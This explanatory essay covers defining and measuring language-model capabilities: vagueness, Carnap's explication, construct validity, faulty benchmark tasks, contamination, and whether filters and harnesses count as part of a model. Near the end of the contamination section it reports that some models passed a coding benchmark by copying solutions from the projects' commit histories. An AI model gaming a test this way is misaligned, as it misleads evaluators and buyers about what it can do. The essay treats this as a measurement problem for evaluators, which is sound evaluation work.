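Epistemicists think that there is a sharp boundary, perhaps between models 712 and 713, but that nobody can know where it is. Timothy Williamson, the best-known epistemicist, argues that the boundary depends on how people are disposed to use the word, in ways too complicated to trace. We could know that model 713 can reason only if model 712 can too, since otherwise we would be right by luck. Epistemicism keeps ordinary logic intact, but most philosophers find it hard to believe that such loose usage sets such an exact boundary. Epistemicists reply that words get much of their meaning by default, without anyone deciding on it.

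An epistemicist should never present a cutoff as a discovery. When a mistake would be serious, they should set the cutoff to one side of the borderline cases, and the right side depends on which mistake they most need to avoid. A buyer who needs a model that can definitely reason should require 900 puzzles, while a safety team that wants to take precautions with every model that can reason should start taking them at 600.

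On theories with degrees of truth, "model 700 can reason" can be partly true. Suppose that "model $k$ can't reason" is true to degree $1 - k/1000$. In a standard version of the theory, a conditional loses as much truth as there is between its first part and its second:

$$v(P \rightarrow Q) = \min\left(1,\; 1 - v(P) + v(Q)\right)$$

Each step of the sorites then has a truth value of 0.999, which is why it looks convincing. Over 1,000 steps, the losses of 0.001 add up to 1, so the conclusion is completely false.

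Critics ask where the numbers come from. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Vagueness* gives one possible answer for "tall". It models the threshold for tallness as a bell curve centered on 180 cm, with a standard deviation of 5 cm. Someone 180 cm tall exceeds half of the thresholds, and someone 185 cm tall exceeds 84% of them. A researcher could survey what people require before they say a model can reason, and draw the same kind of curve from their answers.

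Critics also complain that the theory replaces one artificial line with infinitely many, such as the one between sentences that are 0.70 true and those that are 0.71 true. Mark Sainsbury commented that "you do not improve a bad idea by iterating it". A defender can answer that iterating can improve an approximation, as when polygons with more and more sides get closer to a circle.

Someone who believes in degrees of truth should report the score and avoid a cutoff where possible. But a company either buys a model or doesn't, so it eventually has to turn the degree into a yes or a no.

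*Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence* (2021) matches approaches in AI policy to philosophical accounts of vagueness, and describes each approach as only a partial response. People who write definitions don't need to decide which account is right, because on every account, further research could not tell us the score at which reasoning begins. If a decision needs a cutoff, somebody has to choose it.

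### Reporting, stipulating and making precise

A reporting definition describes how people already use a word. For example, the Cambridge Dictionary defines intelligence partly as the ability to "understand and learn well". Such a definition can be true or false, and an accurate one is as vague as the word it describes. Chen (2026), in *On the universal definition of intelligence*, objects that "learn well" can mean different things for different individuals, especially when we compare people with AI.

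A stipulative definition assigns a word a meaning regardless of how people use it. It can't be false, but it can mislead. If a company stipulates that "reasoning" means writing text before the answer, many readers will forget the stipulation and think of logic.

A precising definition draws a line through the borderline cases of a vague term without reclassifying the clear ones. Suppose that, on a given set of 1,000 puzzles, models that solve fewer than 600 clearly can't reason and models that solve at least 900 clearly can. Defining "can reason" as solving at least 750 keeps those classifications and sets a cutoff for the models in between. A definition with a cutoff of 300 would not be precising, because it would include models that clearly can't reason.

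How people use a term is evidence for a reporting definition of it, but usage can't show that a cutoff of 750 is better than one of 760. Anyone who proposes a precising definition therefore has to explain why their cutoff suits their purpose.

### Carnap's method of explication

Sometimes even the clear cases are worth changing. The philosopher Rudolf Carnap had a method for this, which he called explication and explained most fully in a 1950 book on probability. It replaces an inexact concept with a more exact one that serves the same purpose better. Carnap thought an explication could be more or less satisfactory but not right or wrong, because the original concept is too inexact to determine a correct answer.

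He began by clarifying the old concept informally. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Explication* illustrates this with "true". We can give a synonym ("accurate") and set aside uses that we don't mean, such as "a true democracy". It is easy to get this step wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methodology* describes how Carnap, in his own first edition, failed to keep apart two senses in which evidence "confirms" a hypothesis. It might make the hypothesis probable, or it might only make it more probable than before:

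$$P(H \mid E) > \tau \qquad \text{or} \qquad P(H \mid E) > P(H)$$

"The evidence confirms the hypothesis" can mean that the hypothesis's probability given the evidence exceeds a threshold $\tau$, or that the evidence raises its probability. If $\tau$ is 90%, evidence that raises the probability from 1% to 10% confirms the hypothesis only in the second sense. People who mix the two senses can end up proving that every statement confirms every other. "Our model can now reason" invites a similar mistake, because it could mean that the model passes some threshold or only that it has improved.

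After clarifying the old concept, we state explicit rules for using the new one. Carnap then judged the replacement on four criteria, all of them matters of degree:

- **Similarity.** We should be able to use the new concept in most cases where people used the old one. Large differences are acceptable if they bring benefits elsewhere. Zoologists, for example, gained by no longer counting whales as fish.
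- **Exactness.** The rules should leave less room for interpretation. Carnap sympathised with a definition by the philosopher Arne Naess. If $I(T)$ is the set of admissible interpretations of a term $T$, then $U$ is more precise than $T$ when $I(U)$ isn't empty and $I(U) \subsetneq I(T)$. A cutoff "between 700 and 800" is therefore more precise than one "between 600 and 900". A cutoff of exactly 300 isn't, because it was never an admissible interpretation.
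- **Fruitfulness.** The new concept should help us to state general laws and to connect the subject with other things we know.
- **Simplicity.** This matters least, and mainly helps to choose between concepts that are otherwise about equally good.

In 2006, the International Astronomical Union defined a planet as a body that orbits the Sun, is massive enough for its gravity to make it nearly round, and has cleared the neighbourhood around its orbit. Pluto lost its status as a planet, but the other eight kept theirs, and astronomers could use the definition to classify newly discovered objects.

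Carnap's favourite pattern of progress is from classifying concepts to comparative and then quantitative ones, as with "warm", "warmer" and temperature. "Warm" sorts things into groups. "Warmer" puts them in order, so it can distinguish two objects that are both warm. Temperature is a quantity that physicists can use in laws, such as those describing how the pressure of a gas changes as it heats up. For language models, the corresponding steps are "can reason", "better at reasoning" and a score. A score is also a number, but it is as useful as a temperature only if we can learn something from it about more than the test itself.

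Chen applied the four criteria to six definitions of intelligence. Speed at running 100 metres would be a simple and exact definition, but it has almost nothing to do with what we mean by the word. IQ scores do much better, since they are exact enough and have been very fruitful in research on people. But animals and infants can't take the test, and a developer can train an AI on each part of it separately without making the AI more intelligent elsewhere. Chen prefers his own definition, based on predicting the future and benefiting from the predictions. The criteria rely on judgement, so someone else could apply them carefully and rank the definitions differently.

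### Two definitions of "better at reasoning"

Suppose two developers disagree about whose model is better at reasoning. They have agreed that they mean the ordinary sense and that they are interested in logic puzzles. Working out from a list of clues who sits next to whom is a clear case of reasoning, and remembering the answer from the training data clearly isn't. They are less sure about a model that finds the answer but loses it when someone renames the people at the table. One developer proposes an accuracy definition and the other a stability definition:

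- **Accuracy.** The better model is the one that solves a larger share of the puzzles.
- **Stability.** The better model is the one that solves a larger share of the puzzles in every one of several wordings with the same logic.

The stability definition adapts two measures from Højer. Let $\kappa(\cdot \mid x)$ be the probabilities that a model assigns to its possible outputs after reading $x$, and let $t(x)$ be a rewording that preserves the logic. The first measure, $\epsilon_T$, limits how far the probabilities may move under any such rewording:

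$$V\left(\kappa(\cdot \mid x),\; \kappa(\cdot \mid t(x))\right) \leq \epsilon_T$$

$V$ is the total variation distance, the largest gap between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any set of outputs. If the only possible answers are "yes" and "no", and the model says "yes" with probability 0.9 before the names change and 0.7 afterwards, $V$ is 0.2. The other measure concerns a rule of inference $r$. Whenever $y$ follows from $x$ by that rule, the model must satisfy

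$$\kappa(y \mid x) \geq 1 - \delta_r$$

Stability alone isn't enough, because a model that answers "I don't know" to everything has an $\epsilon_T$ of 0. Both measures also depend on the worst case, so one strange puzzle can give a good model a bad result. Counting the puzzles that a model solves in every wording avoids both problems. Højer doesn't propose this as a definition of reasoning. He thinks his measures would show only how stable a model's output is, and would prefer researchers to say "inference".

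The two definitions can rank models differently. Suppose two models try 100 puzzles, each worded in two ways. Model A solves 60 puzzles in both wordings, 20 only in the first, and 20 only in the second. Model B solves 70 in both wordings and 30 in neither. A is better by the accuracy definition because it gets 80% right in each wording, while B gets 70%. B is better by the stability definition because it solves 70 puzzles in both wordings, while A solves 60.

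| Criterion | Accuracy | Stability |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity | Weaker, since a remembered answer counts as reasoning | Stronger, since we expect someone who reasons to cope with new names |
| Exactness | High, given published puzzles and answers | Slightly lower, since someone must decide which rewordings preserve the logic |
| Fruitfulness | Easy to test, but may say little about use outside the test | Probably a better guide where people phrase the same problem differently |
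| Simplicity | Simpler | Needs several runs per puzzle |

Højer mentions an experiment in which models did better on some tasks after producing nonsensical intermediate steps. Accuracy can apparently rise without any improvement in logic, which makes it a weaker match for what people ordinarily mean by "reasoning". Stability isn't a perfect match either, because rewording also misleads people, and we don't conclude that people can't reason.

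The developers need evidence to judge which definition is more fruitful. Chen suggests checking whether a subject that does better on the test also does better in similar real situations. The developers could give both models to the same customers and see which definition better predicts how many errors the customers find.

Stability seems the better choice for a product whose users all phrase their questions differently. Accuracy is probably enough for a mathematician whose software checks every answer, since she only has to try again after a wrong one. It is also possible to keep both definitions, as Carnap did when he distinguished two concepts of probability, probability₁ and probability₂. An announcement would be clearer, though, if it said "more accurate on logic puzzles" and "more stable when we reword them" instead of numbering kinds of reasoning.

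### Does a new definition change the subject?

In 1963, the philosopher P. F. Strawson objected that replacing an everyday concept with a scientific one would not solve a philosophical problem about the everyday concept, but only "change the subject". He compared it to offering a physiology textbook to someone who says with a sigh that he wishes he understood the human heart. He had no objection to exact concepts for scientific purposes. But someone who asks whether a model reasons may be wondering whether anything in it is thinking. Telling her that it solves 70% of the puzzles in every wording wouldn't answer that question.

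Carnap replied that there is no sharp line between everyday and scientific language. He thought that people often only think they know how to use an everyday word, and that some of their problems disappear once stated more precisely. Schroeder and Preston (2019), in *Explication, description and enlightenment*, side with Strawson. They argue that a concept can serve us well even if philosophers invent a case it doesn't settle. If a machine turned one person into two identical copies, we wouldn't know whether both were the original person, but that doesn't make our concept of a person defective.

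They also present a dilemma for Patrick Maher, who defended explication by arguing that results about the new concept can help answer the original question. If the new concept differs considerably from the old one, the results don't carry over. If it hardly differs, we could have answered the original question directly.

Precising definitions partly escape this dilemma. Model 950 passes with a cutoff of 750 and would pass at any other admissible cutoff, so we can also say in ordinary language that it can reason. Model 760 passes only because we chose 750, so anyone who says it "can reason" without mentioning the cutoff has changed the subject, as Strawson feared. The cutoff is still useful because it lets us classify model 760, which we can't do with the ordinary word alone.

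### When precision doesn't help

Carnap conceded that a more exact concept can be less fruitful. He described psychologists who defined a quantity by an exact description of tests, hoping to find laws connecting it with other things, but found none and eventually dropped the concept. A "reasoning score" reported to one decimal place could fail in the same way. If it predicts nothing outside the test, a rough comparison that does predict something is better, even if it leaves some pairs of models unranked. Fruitfulness is one of Carnap's criteria for judging explications, so this kind of failure is a reason to reject some explications but not the whole method.

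A harder objection to answer comes from the philosopher W. B. Gallie, who argued in 1956 that some concepts, such as art and democracy, are "essentially contested". Everyone who uses such a concept agrees that it stands for something valuable with several parts, but people weigh the parts differently and can defend their weightings with respectable arguments, so no definition of it can be neutral.

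"Intelligent" seems to be a contested term, since it is a compliment and people disagree about how much creativity, knowledge or speed should count. Most narrower capability terms are probably closer to "solves logic puzzles in every wording", which isn't contested in this way. A contested word can be given several precise definitions under different names, and people can compare models on each without agreeing on which one is the right meaning of the word. But when a law uses the word, a court needs one meaning, so legislators have to make a value judgement. They should defend it as one instead of presenting their definition as a technical finding.

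### How much precision is enough

A definition is precise enough for a decision if every interpretation it allows leads to the same decision in the cases likely to come up. Suppose a company will buy a model only if it "can reason", which the company defines as solving some minimum number of puzzles between 700 and 800. If the candidates solve 640 and 850, the company doesn't need a more exact cutoff, because it would reject the first and accept the second at any cutoff in that range.

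A candidate that answers 760 of 1,000 questions correctly would pass with a cutoff of 750 and fail with a cutoff of 780, so the company would have to narrow the range. It should base the cutoff on the consequences of wrong answers, since the definition of "reason" doesn't determine one. If its staff can correct at most 230 wrong answers in every 1,000, the cutoff is 770 and the candidate fails.

Before it sees the scores, the company should check that its definition is precise enough to give a clear decision for each plausible score. Regulators who write rules for models that don't exist yet know much less about the cases they will face, so they need a sharper line or an official with the authority to decide unclear cases.

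The same rule applies when choosing between definitions. In the earlier example, one of models A and B is more accurate and the other is more stable, so a buyer has to work out how much its users' wording will vary.

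## Choosing tasks that stand for the capability

Even with a definition of "better at coding", we still have to choose which tasks to give the models. Nobody can test a model on every possible program, so a few hundred tasks have to stand for the rest. If those tasks are poorly chosen, the model with the higher score may not be the better programmer, even if the scoring is accurate. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability it is meant to measure.

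### From a concept to a score

Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, divide measurement into four levels, which they adapt from work in political science, where researchers have long had to measure contested things like democracy. For "better at coding", the levels could look like this:

1. The background concept is everything people mean by the phrase. It includes writing new programs, repairing faults, keeping code readable and secure, and perhaps advising a client not to build the program at all.
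2. The systematised concept is one explicit definition, together with the observable signs of it. Suppose we choose "able to repair reported faults in existing software without breaking anything else". The signs are that the fault is gone and that whatever worked before still works, and a repair counts only if both are true.
3. The measurement instrument is the procedure for observing and scoring those signs. SWE-bench Verified, for example, is a benchmark of 500 tasks from open-source projects. According to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), the model gets a description of a fault and the code as it was before programmers fixed it. Two sets of automatic tests, which the model can't see, then check whether the fault is gone and whether everything else still works.
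4. The measurements are the results, such as a score of 80.9%.

People can dispute either a comparison's definition of the capability or the instrument used to measure it. A web designer who says that coding also includes making a page look right can dispute the definition without knowing how the benchmark works. An engineer who finds that the tests reject correct repairs may accept the definition but dispute the instrument. Wallach and colleagues complain that AI researchers often jump straight from the background concept to the instrument, which makes it hard to know what they are measuring. MATH, a set of mathematics problems, was meant to measure "problem-solving abilities", and FrontierMath was meant to measure "AI's potential contributions to mathematical research".

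Researchers skip the definition partly because writing one is hard. In *AI-Assisted Systematization for Evaluating GenAI Systems*, Agarwal, Sheng and colleagues (2026) describe two common failures: definitions that leave the scope open and definitions that exclude cases they should cover. They asked an expert to rate three structured definitions of hate-based rhetoric, including one they had translated from a published paper, and all three scored 1 out of 5 for clarity. Researchers may be tempted to define a concept by what is easy to measure instead. For coding, repairs are an easy choice because open-source projects keep records of faults and their fixes. Good advice to clients is harder to measure because no one keeps comparable records of it.

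The concept isn't the only thing that needs a definition. Chouldechova, Atalla and colleagues (2024), in *A Shared Standard for Valid Measurement of Generative AI Systems' Capabilities*, put measurement tasks into one sentence: measure the amount of a concept in instances from a population. They think that researchers should pay as much attention to the other three terms as to the concept. Here is the coding example in that form:

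| Term | What we want to know | What SWE-bench Verified provides |
|---|---|---|
| Amount | How likely the model is to succeed | Share of tasks it solves |
| Concept | Repairing a reported fault without breaking anything else | All the tests pass |
| Instances | The model's changes to the code | One change for each of 500 tasks |
| Population | Faults in the software that we work on | Faults from 12 open-source Python projects, minus tasks that engineers judged unsuitable |

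The last row is the weakest for most buyers. A company that writes its software in TypeScript gets no direct evidence from these results about how well a model works in that language. CAIS's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* describes a harder benchmark with 731 public tasks in Python, Go, TypeScript and JavaScript.

The wrong population can also distort the amount. Chouldechova and colleagues imagine a team that wants to know how often a search assistant stereotypes people in normal use. If the team uses prompts designed to provoke stereotypes, it will greatly overestimate that rate.

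### Evidence that a test measures the ability

We can't look up a model's true coding ability and compare it with the score, so the evidence for a test's validity is indirect. Psychologists distinguish several kinds of evidence, though authors use the names slightly differently.

A test has content validity if its tasks cover the important parts of the ability and nothing else. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) uses the example of AIME, a mathematics exam that students take without calculators. Its problems use numbers that are easy to work with by hand, so a model's score wouldn't predict how well it handles large numbers. Similarly, a benchmark of only code repairs has poor content validity for coding in general, but it may be fine for measuring repair ability.

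A test has convergent validity when its scores agree with those from other tests of the same or a similar ability. If model A beats model B on one set of repairs, it should usually beat B on a set that somebody else put together. But agreement across many models is weak evidence about any two of them. Suppose two tests rank ten models in the same order, except that the top two are swapped. The rank correlation is 0.99, but a different model comes first on each test.

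A test has discriminant validity when its scores don't correlate with anything outside the ability being measured. Mathematics scores fall short of this if they correlate with how often particular numbers appear in a model's training data, an example given by Wallach and colleagues. The required answer format can also affect scores. In the review by Bean and colleagues, 21.1% of benchmarks required answers in a specific format, which can itself be difficult for models to produce. One model could score lower than another because it misplaces brackets.

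Criterion validity means that scores predict an outcome people care about. Someone might choose a model to fill in tax forms because it scores high on reasoning. Freiesleben (2026), in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, would first want evidence that models with higher reasoning scores are better at filling in the forms. For coding, the outcome could be the share of a model's changes that a project's maintainers accept. Evidence of this kind is the most useful to a buyer, but it is expensive to collect, and the outcome also depends on how well staff use the model.

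All of this evidence applies only to a particular purpose and population. A test validated for choosing a programming assistant may not be valid for deciding whether a model could write dangerous software. Wallach and colleagues also count the consequences of a measurement as part of its validity. If buyers choose models by their scores on repairs, for example, developers have a reason to train for repairs and neglect the rest of programming.

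### Three accounts of construct validity

Suppose model A scores 10 points higher than model B on a coding benchmark. Psychologists have three main accounts of what must be true for this to count as a lead in coding ability.

Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl proposed the network account in 1955. They thought an ability gets its meaning from its relations to other abilities and to things we can observe, which together form a "nomological network". Researchers would write down the relations they expect before testing anything. They might expect models that code well to be good at predicting what a program will do and at keeping track of details, and expect no connection with emotional intelligence. Then they would test many models on all of these. A's lead counts if the scores follow the expected pattern and A isn't a glaring exception to it, as it would be if it were ahead on the coding benchmark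 but far behind B at predicting what programs do.

When test scores don't match the relationships predicted by a theoretical network of abilities, either the test or the network could be mistaken, and it is often unclear which. Freiesleben, who defends using such networks for language models, would usually suspect the test first because benchmark design is still immature. For reasoning, he suggests starting with the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory of human abilities, which places narrow tasks at the bottom, broad abilities such as reasoning and working memory above them, and a general factor at the top. A model's reasoning score would be a weighted average of its scores on tasks such as syllogisms and number sequences, and it should rise with the model's working memory score. He admits that a model's abilities may be related differently from a person's, but thinks readers will understand "reasoning"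 in the human sense anyway.

On the inferential account, which Samuel Messick set out in 1989 and Michael Kane later refined, validity belongs to the conclusions that people draw from the scores. "A scored higher, so we should buy A" contains several steps:

1. A did better on these tasks.
2. A would do better on other tasks of the same kind.
3. A would do better on our work.
4. The advantage is worth the price.

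Each step needs its own evidence, and how much depends on what is at stake. The same 10 points might justify a purchase but not a claim in a safety assessment. Critics say this makes validity so broad that it includes the ethics of using the test. Freiesleben adds that the account does little to help us work out what coding ability is.

In 2004, Denny Borsboom and two colleagues defended the causal account, which holds that a test measures an ability only if the ability exists and differences in it cause differences in the scores. Model A would therefore need to have more of something inside it than model B, and that difference would have to cause the 10-point gap. This is very hard to show. Researchers have traced the mechanisms behind some narrow behaviours, such as addition, but not behind anything as broad as reasoning. Freiesleben concludes that the account is too demanding for language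 models. Borsboom would answer that no correlation is strong enough to show that a test measures an ability.

The network account is probably the best working method, because running a model on fifty more benchmarks is much easier than getting a thousand people to sit fifty more tests. A buyer mainly needs the inferential account, since she wants to reach a decision rather than a theory of coding. The causal account seems too strict as a requirement, but it best explains why we should ignore a lead that comes from memorised answers, which raise a model's score without making it better at coding.

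### Separating abilities from size

The network account is hard to apply to language models in practice because larger models tend to do better at nearly everything, so scores on different tests rise together even if the tests have little in common. Kearns (2025) tried to separate models' abilities from their size in an Oxford master's thesis, *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*. The thesis used scores for 4,395 models from the OpenLLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of downloadable models, on 19 kinds of task, such as detecting sarcasm and keeping track of shuffled objects.

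Psychologists usually handle such data with a latent factor model:

$$B = LF + E$$

In the latent factor model, $B$ is the table of scores, $F$ contains each AI model's unobserved abilities, $L$ describes how much each task depends on each ability, and $E$ is the error specific to each task. This method leaves out the AI model's size, which has no equivalent in people. Observational scaling laws, a rival method from computer science, compress the scores into a few numbers and use these to predict results on other tasks. This method has no $E$, so the effect of a task's odd answer format ends up in the estimated abilities. With both methods, Kearns found one dominant factor that rose with the AI model's number of parameters. In the latent factor model, this factor accounted for 72% of the shared variation.

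Kearns's own "structured capabilities model" keeps the error term and lets the abilities depend on the number of parameters $n$:

$$B' = L\,(w \log n + \epsilon) + E$$

Here $w$ describes how much each ability grows with size, and $\epsilon$ is the part of a model's ability that size doesn't explain. $B'$ contains the scores, transformed to account for lucky guesses and for scores leveling off near the top and bottom.

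The dominant factor disappeared. The three largest factors now accounted for 41%, 36% and 14% of the shared variation, and Kearns interprets them roughly as simple counting and parsing, reasoning with common sense, and keeping track of many steps. But a version that transformed the scores and left out size gave almost the same split (41%, 37% and 14%), so the transformation seems to explain most of the change. Including size did improve the model's fit relative to its complexity, and the three factors still rose with size.

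To test the predictions, Kearns left out one kind of task at a time, estimated abilities from the other 18, and fitted their relation to the missing task on the lowest 80% of its scores. The model then had to predict the top 20%. The results below are averages over all 19 tasks:

| Method | Mean squared error |
|---|---|
| Structured capabilities model | 1.16 |
| Observational scaling laws | 1.47 |
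| Size alone | 3.56 |

We don't yet know whether the new model predicts better than observational scaling laws, its closest alternative. It did better on 12 of the 19 tasks, but the difference in average error was not statistically significant (p = 0.64). About 70% of that difference comes from a single task, working out when someone could have been somewhere.

If the method works, an evaluator could report that A leads B at keeping track of many steps and trails it in common sense, instead of comparing 19 scores one by one. The names of the factors would still be interpretations. The method also needs parameter counts, which companies like OpenAI and Anthropic don't publish for their main models. Kearns disagrees with Freiesleben about where to start, and expects theories of human abilities to become distorted when people apply them to language models. Starting from the models' own results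 avoids that risk, but the resulting factors may not match any word used in announcements.

### What benchmark designers do in practice

Few designers collect much of this evidence. Bean and colleagues started with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. A keyword search left 2,189, and a language model narrowed these to 522. Then 29 experts read those and kept 445 that introduced a new benchmark or substantially changed an old one.

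| What the designers did | Share of 445 benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Defined what they wanted to measure | 78.2% |
| Gave evidence of construct validity | 53.4% |
| Chose at least some tasks because they were easy to obtain | 27.0% |
| Used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results | 16.0% |
| Used complete real-world tasks | Under 10% |

The first figure looks better than it is, because 47.8% of those definitions were of contested concepts, such as harmlessness. All the shares are approximate, since two experts who independently read 46 of the papers agreed only moderately (0.52, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). The review also doesn't cover benchmarks that companies release without peer review, some of which feature prominently in announcements of new models.

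A benchmark with weaknesses can still be good enough for a narrow claim. Bean and colleagues judged GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, generally valid for measuring performance on such problems, but were less comfortable with its use as evidence of logical reasoning. "A is better than B at grade-school mathematics" needs much less support than "A is better at reasoning", even if both claims cite the same score.

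### Faulty tasks

A good definition and a representative sample don't help if the individual tasks are broken. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 tasks from SWE-bench Verified that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six software engineers reviewed each task. They found serious faults in 82 of the 138 tasks (59.4%), or about 16% of the whole benchmark.

The most common flaw was a test that required details missing from the description. In one task, the tests import a function called `get_annotation`, which the description never mentions, so a correct repair that uses another name fails. In other tasks, the tests checked for work that nobody had requested. One description covers a single bug in a mathematical function, but its tests come from a change that fixed three.

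A model that solved all 418 of the other tasks and none of the 82 faulty ones would score 83.6%. The best score at the time was 80.9%, so a better model had little room to score higher without solving faulty tasks. A worse model could overtake it by guessing or remembering the right names. Suppose model A solves 400 of the other tasks and no faulty ones, while model B solves 385 of the others and 31 faulty ones. B scores higher overall (83.2% to 80.0%), although A solves more of the tasks that measure coding ability (95.7% to 92.1%).

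Removing faulty tasks and rescoring both models can bias the comparison, depending on how the faults were found. OpenAI looked only at tasks that its own model, o3, had trouble solving. Removing just the faulty tasks found this way would erase many of o3's failures but keep all of a rival's failures on faulty tasks that o3 happened to solve. An audit that supports a comparison should choose tasks without regard to which model failed them. It should also include tasks that models usually pass, because their tests may accept wrong answers.

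OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead. In July it published an audit of that benchmark too, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automatic filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. AI agents and a researcher then judged 200 of them broken, while software engineers working separately judged 249 broken. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the public tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation. The engineers were much more likely to report tests that accept incomplete fixes, so the number of tasks judged faulty depends on who reviews them.

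The best score on SWE-Bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that solved all the sound ones and none of the broken ones would score about 70%. A model that scored 80.3% must therefore have passed at least a third of the broken tasks. Some of those passes may be deserved, since a lax test accepts complete repairs as well as incomplete ones. But if one model leads another by a few points near the top of the table, the whole lead could come from broken tasks.

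Mathematics benchmarks have the same problem. In June 2026, Epoch AI published a corrected version of FrontierMath that addressed errors in 42% of the problems. The hardest tier launched with 50 problems and now has 43. GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the corrected set, so its score isn't directly comparable with an older model's score on the original.

### Contamination

Contamination happens when a benchmark's tasks or answers appear in a model's training data. It can happen unintentionally, because many developers train on the same public code that benchmark designers take their tasks from. Bean and colleagues describe a subtler version, in which developers keep the training methods that raise their score on a popular benchmark, and their models gradually become suited to that benchmark even if the answers never appear in the training data.

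OpenAI became suspicious when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. One of them required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the task description didn't explicitly specify. In its written reasoning, the model recalled that later versions of the software had such a parameter.

OpenAI then tested for contamination more systematically. It gave GPT-5 the description and correct repair for each task, and 15 turns to get the model being tested to reproduce what it had memorized. A judge model rated how much the tested model revealed, and where the evidence was strong, another judge checked that GPT-5 hadn't given the answer away. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could all reproduce details of some repairs or descriptions. Gemini did so for one task when given only the task's ID.

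A model that can recite a repair has almost certainly seen it, but models may also benefit from repairs they have seen and can't recite. Contamination does not necessarily cancel out when every model has some, because one model may have seen more of the tasks or remembered them better, which could be enough to reverse their ranking.

To find out how much contamination matters, evaluators can write new tasks of the same kind and see how far each model's score falls. When researchers did this for GSM8K, scores dropped significantly. The difficulty is that the new tasks may simply be harder. An older model, whose training ended before the original tasks were public, can serve as a control:

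| Model | Original tasks | New tasks | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 78% | 12 points |
| B | 85% | 82% | 3 points |
| Older model | 60% | 57% | 3 points |

In this invented example, the older model can't have memorised any of the original tasks, so its drop suggests that the new tasks are about 3 points harder. B dropped by no more than that. A dropped by 9 points more than that, probably because it had seen some of the original tasks, and B is ahead on the new ones. The calculation assumes that harder tasks lower the scores of strong and weak models by about the same number of points, which is only roughly true at best.

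Designers can also make contamination less likely from the start. They can keep some tasks private, generate new ones for each round of testing, or put a "canary string" in the files. A canary string is a unique sequence of characters that developers can search for when they filter their training data, though it works only if they do search for it.

Sometimes a model can find the answer during the test. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-Bench Pro from its rankings after finding that some models were copying solutions from the projects' commit histories, the records of every change to the code. Asking a model what it remembers wouldn't reveal this copying, so evaluators have to remove the later commits before the test or read the logs afterwards.

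## Fixing what is compared and the conditions of the test

Two teams can test the same model on the same well-made tasks and get very different scores because they set the model up differently. Before comparing two models, we therefore have to decide what counts as the model and what conditions to test each one under.

### Weights, harness or product

The claim "Astra is better than Fable 5.1" could be about the models' weights, which are the numbers that training produced. It could also be about the weights inside a particular harness, such as OpenAI's programming tool Codex, or about the products that customers use, with their filters and hidden instructions.

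The philosophers Harding and Sharadin, in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, identify a language model with its weights and architecture. Together these define a function that reads a list of tokens and gives every token in the vocabulary $V$ a score for coming next:

$$p_\theta(x_1, \ldots, x_n) = z, \quad z \in \mathbb{R}^{|V|}$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the weights. To answer a question, the function also needs a tokenizer, which cuts text into tokens, and an inference procedure, which turns the scores into probabilities and picks the next token. Companies usually add filters, tools and instructions that the user never sees. Harding and Sharadin count all of these as background conditions, like the lighting in a room where somebody inspects a vase.

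They regard the boundary between a model and its test conditions as a convention. They propose counting whatever stays fixed across all evaluations of a model as part of the model, and the rest as conditions. Prompts and sampling methods count as conditions because researchers often vary them. If everyone always tested a model behind the same filter, it would make sense to count the filter as part of the model. A harness that chains many calls to a model in complex ways can amount to a new model. Fine-tuning (further training) also produces a new model, because it changes the weights.

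By this rule, the "Fable" columns in OpenAI's September table mix results from different systems. For two tests, OpenAI listed scores from Mythos, which has fewer safeguards, under Fable. On a health test, Claude Opus 5 answered the questions that Fable 5.1 refused. OpenAI left Fable out of three science tests because the model refused most of the questions.

Safety filters may even change which model ranks first. Tamindir's *En İyi Yapay Zeka Ajanı Yeni Testte Yüzde 12'yi Geçemedi* reports the research firm SemiAnalysis's early November results for GDPx, the eleven-field task set mentioned earlier. Claude Opus 5.5 led with 12%, ahead of Gemini 4 Carbon with 10.9% and GPT-6 Astra with 9.6%. SemiAnalysis thinks safety filters held back both Opus 5.5 and Astra. Astra ranks first when the three fields where filters intervened (cybersecurity, biology and alignment) are excluded.

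A biologist choosing a product should go by the results with filters, because the product would refuse her requests too. Those results are a poor guide to what a thief could do with the weights. Leaving out three fields doesn't show that either, because it changes the mix of tasks, and Astra might still do badly at biology with its filters off.

Harding and Sharadin would say that a model behind a perfect filter has an ability in general but lacks it in that deployment. Both can be true, so a claim about a filtered model has to specify whether it means the model's general ability or its ability in that deployment.

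### When success is evidence of a capability

Asking a model once isn't enough to find out whether it can do something, since one correct answer could be luck and one wrong answer could be due to the conditions. Harding and Sharadin imagine an expert, Kevin, who can tell Ming vases from forgeries but might fail in a dark room. They think most people who work on machine learning therefore hold, at least implicitly, that a model can do X if there are some conditions in which it reliably does X.

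Harding and Sharadin find this too generous. Kevin might classify every vase correctly because he has memorised the labels, or because the forgeries in this collection happen to be the ones in the worst condition. Similarly, BERT, an early language model, did well on tests of whether one sentence follows from another, but largely by using shortcuts, such as assuming that a sentence follows if it shares enough words with the first. Its performance dropped on examples where the shortcuts gave the wrong answer.

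Their own definition adds a condition. A model can do X if and only if there is some set of background conditions in which the following reliably holds: if the model's output is best explained by its being directed at X, then the model succeeds at X. In symbols:

$$M \text{ can do } X \iff \exists B: \; T_B(q) \rightarrow S_B(q) \;\text{ reliably, across queries } q$$

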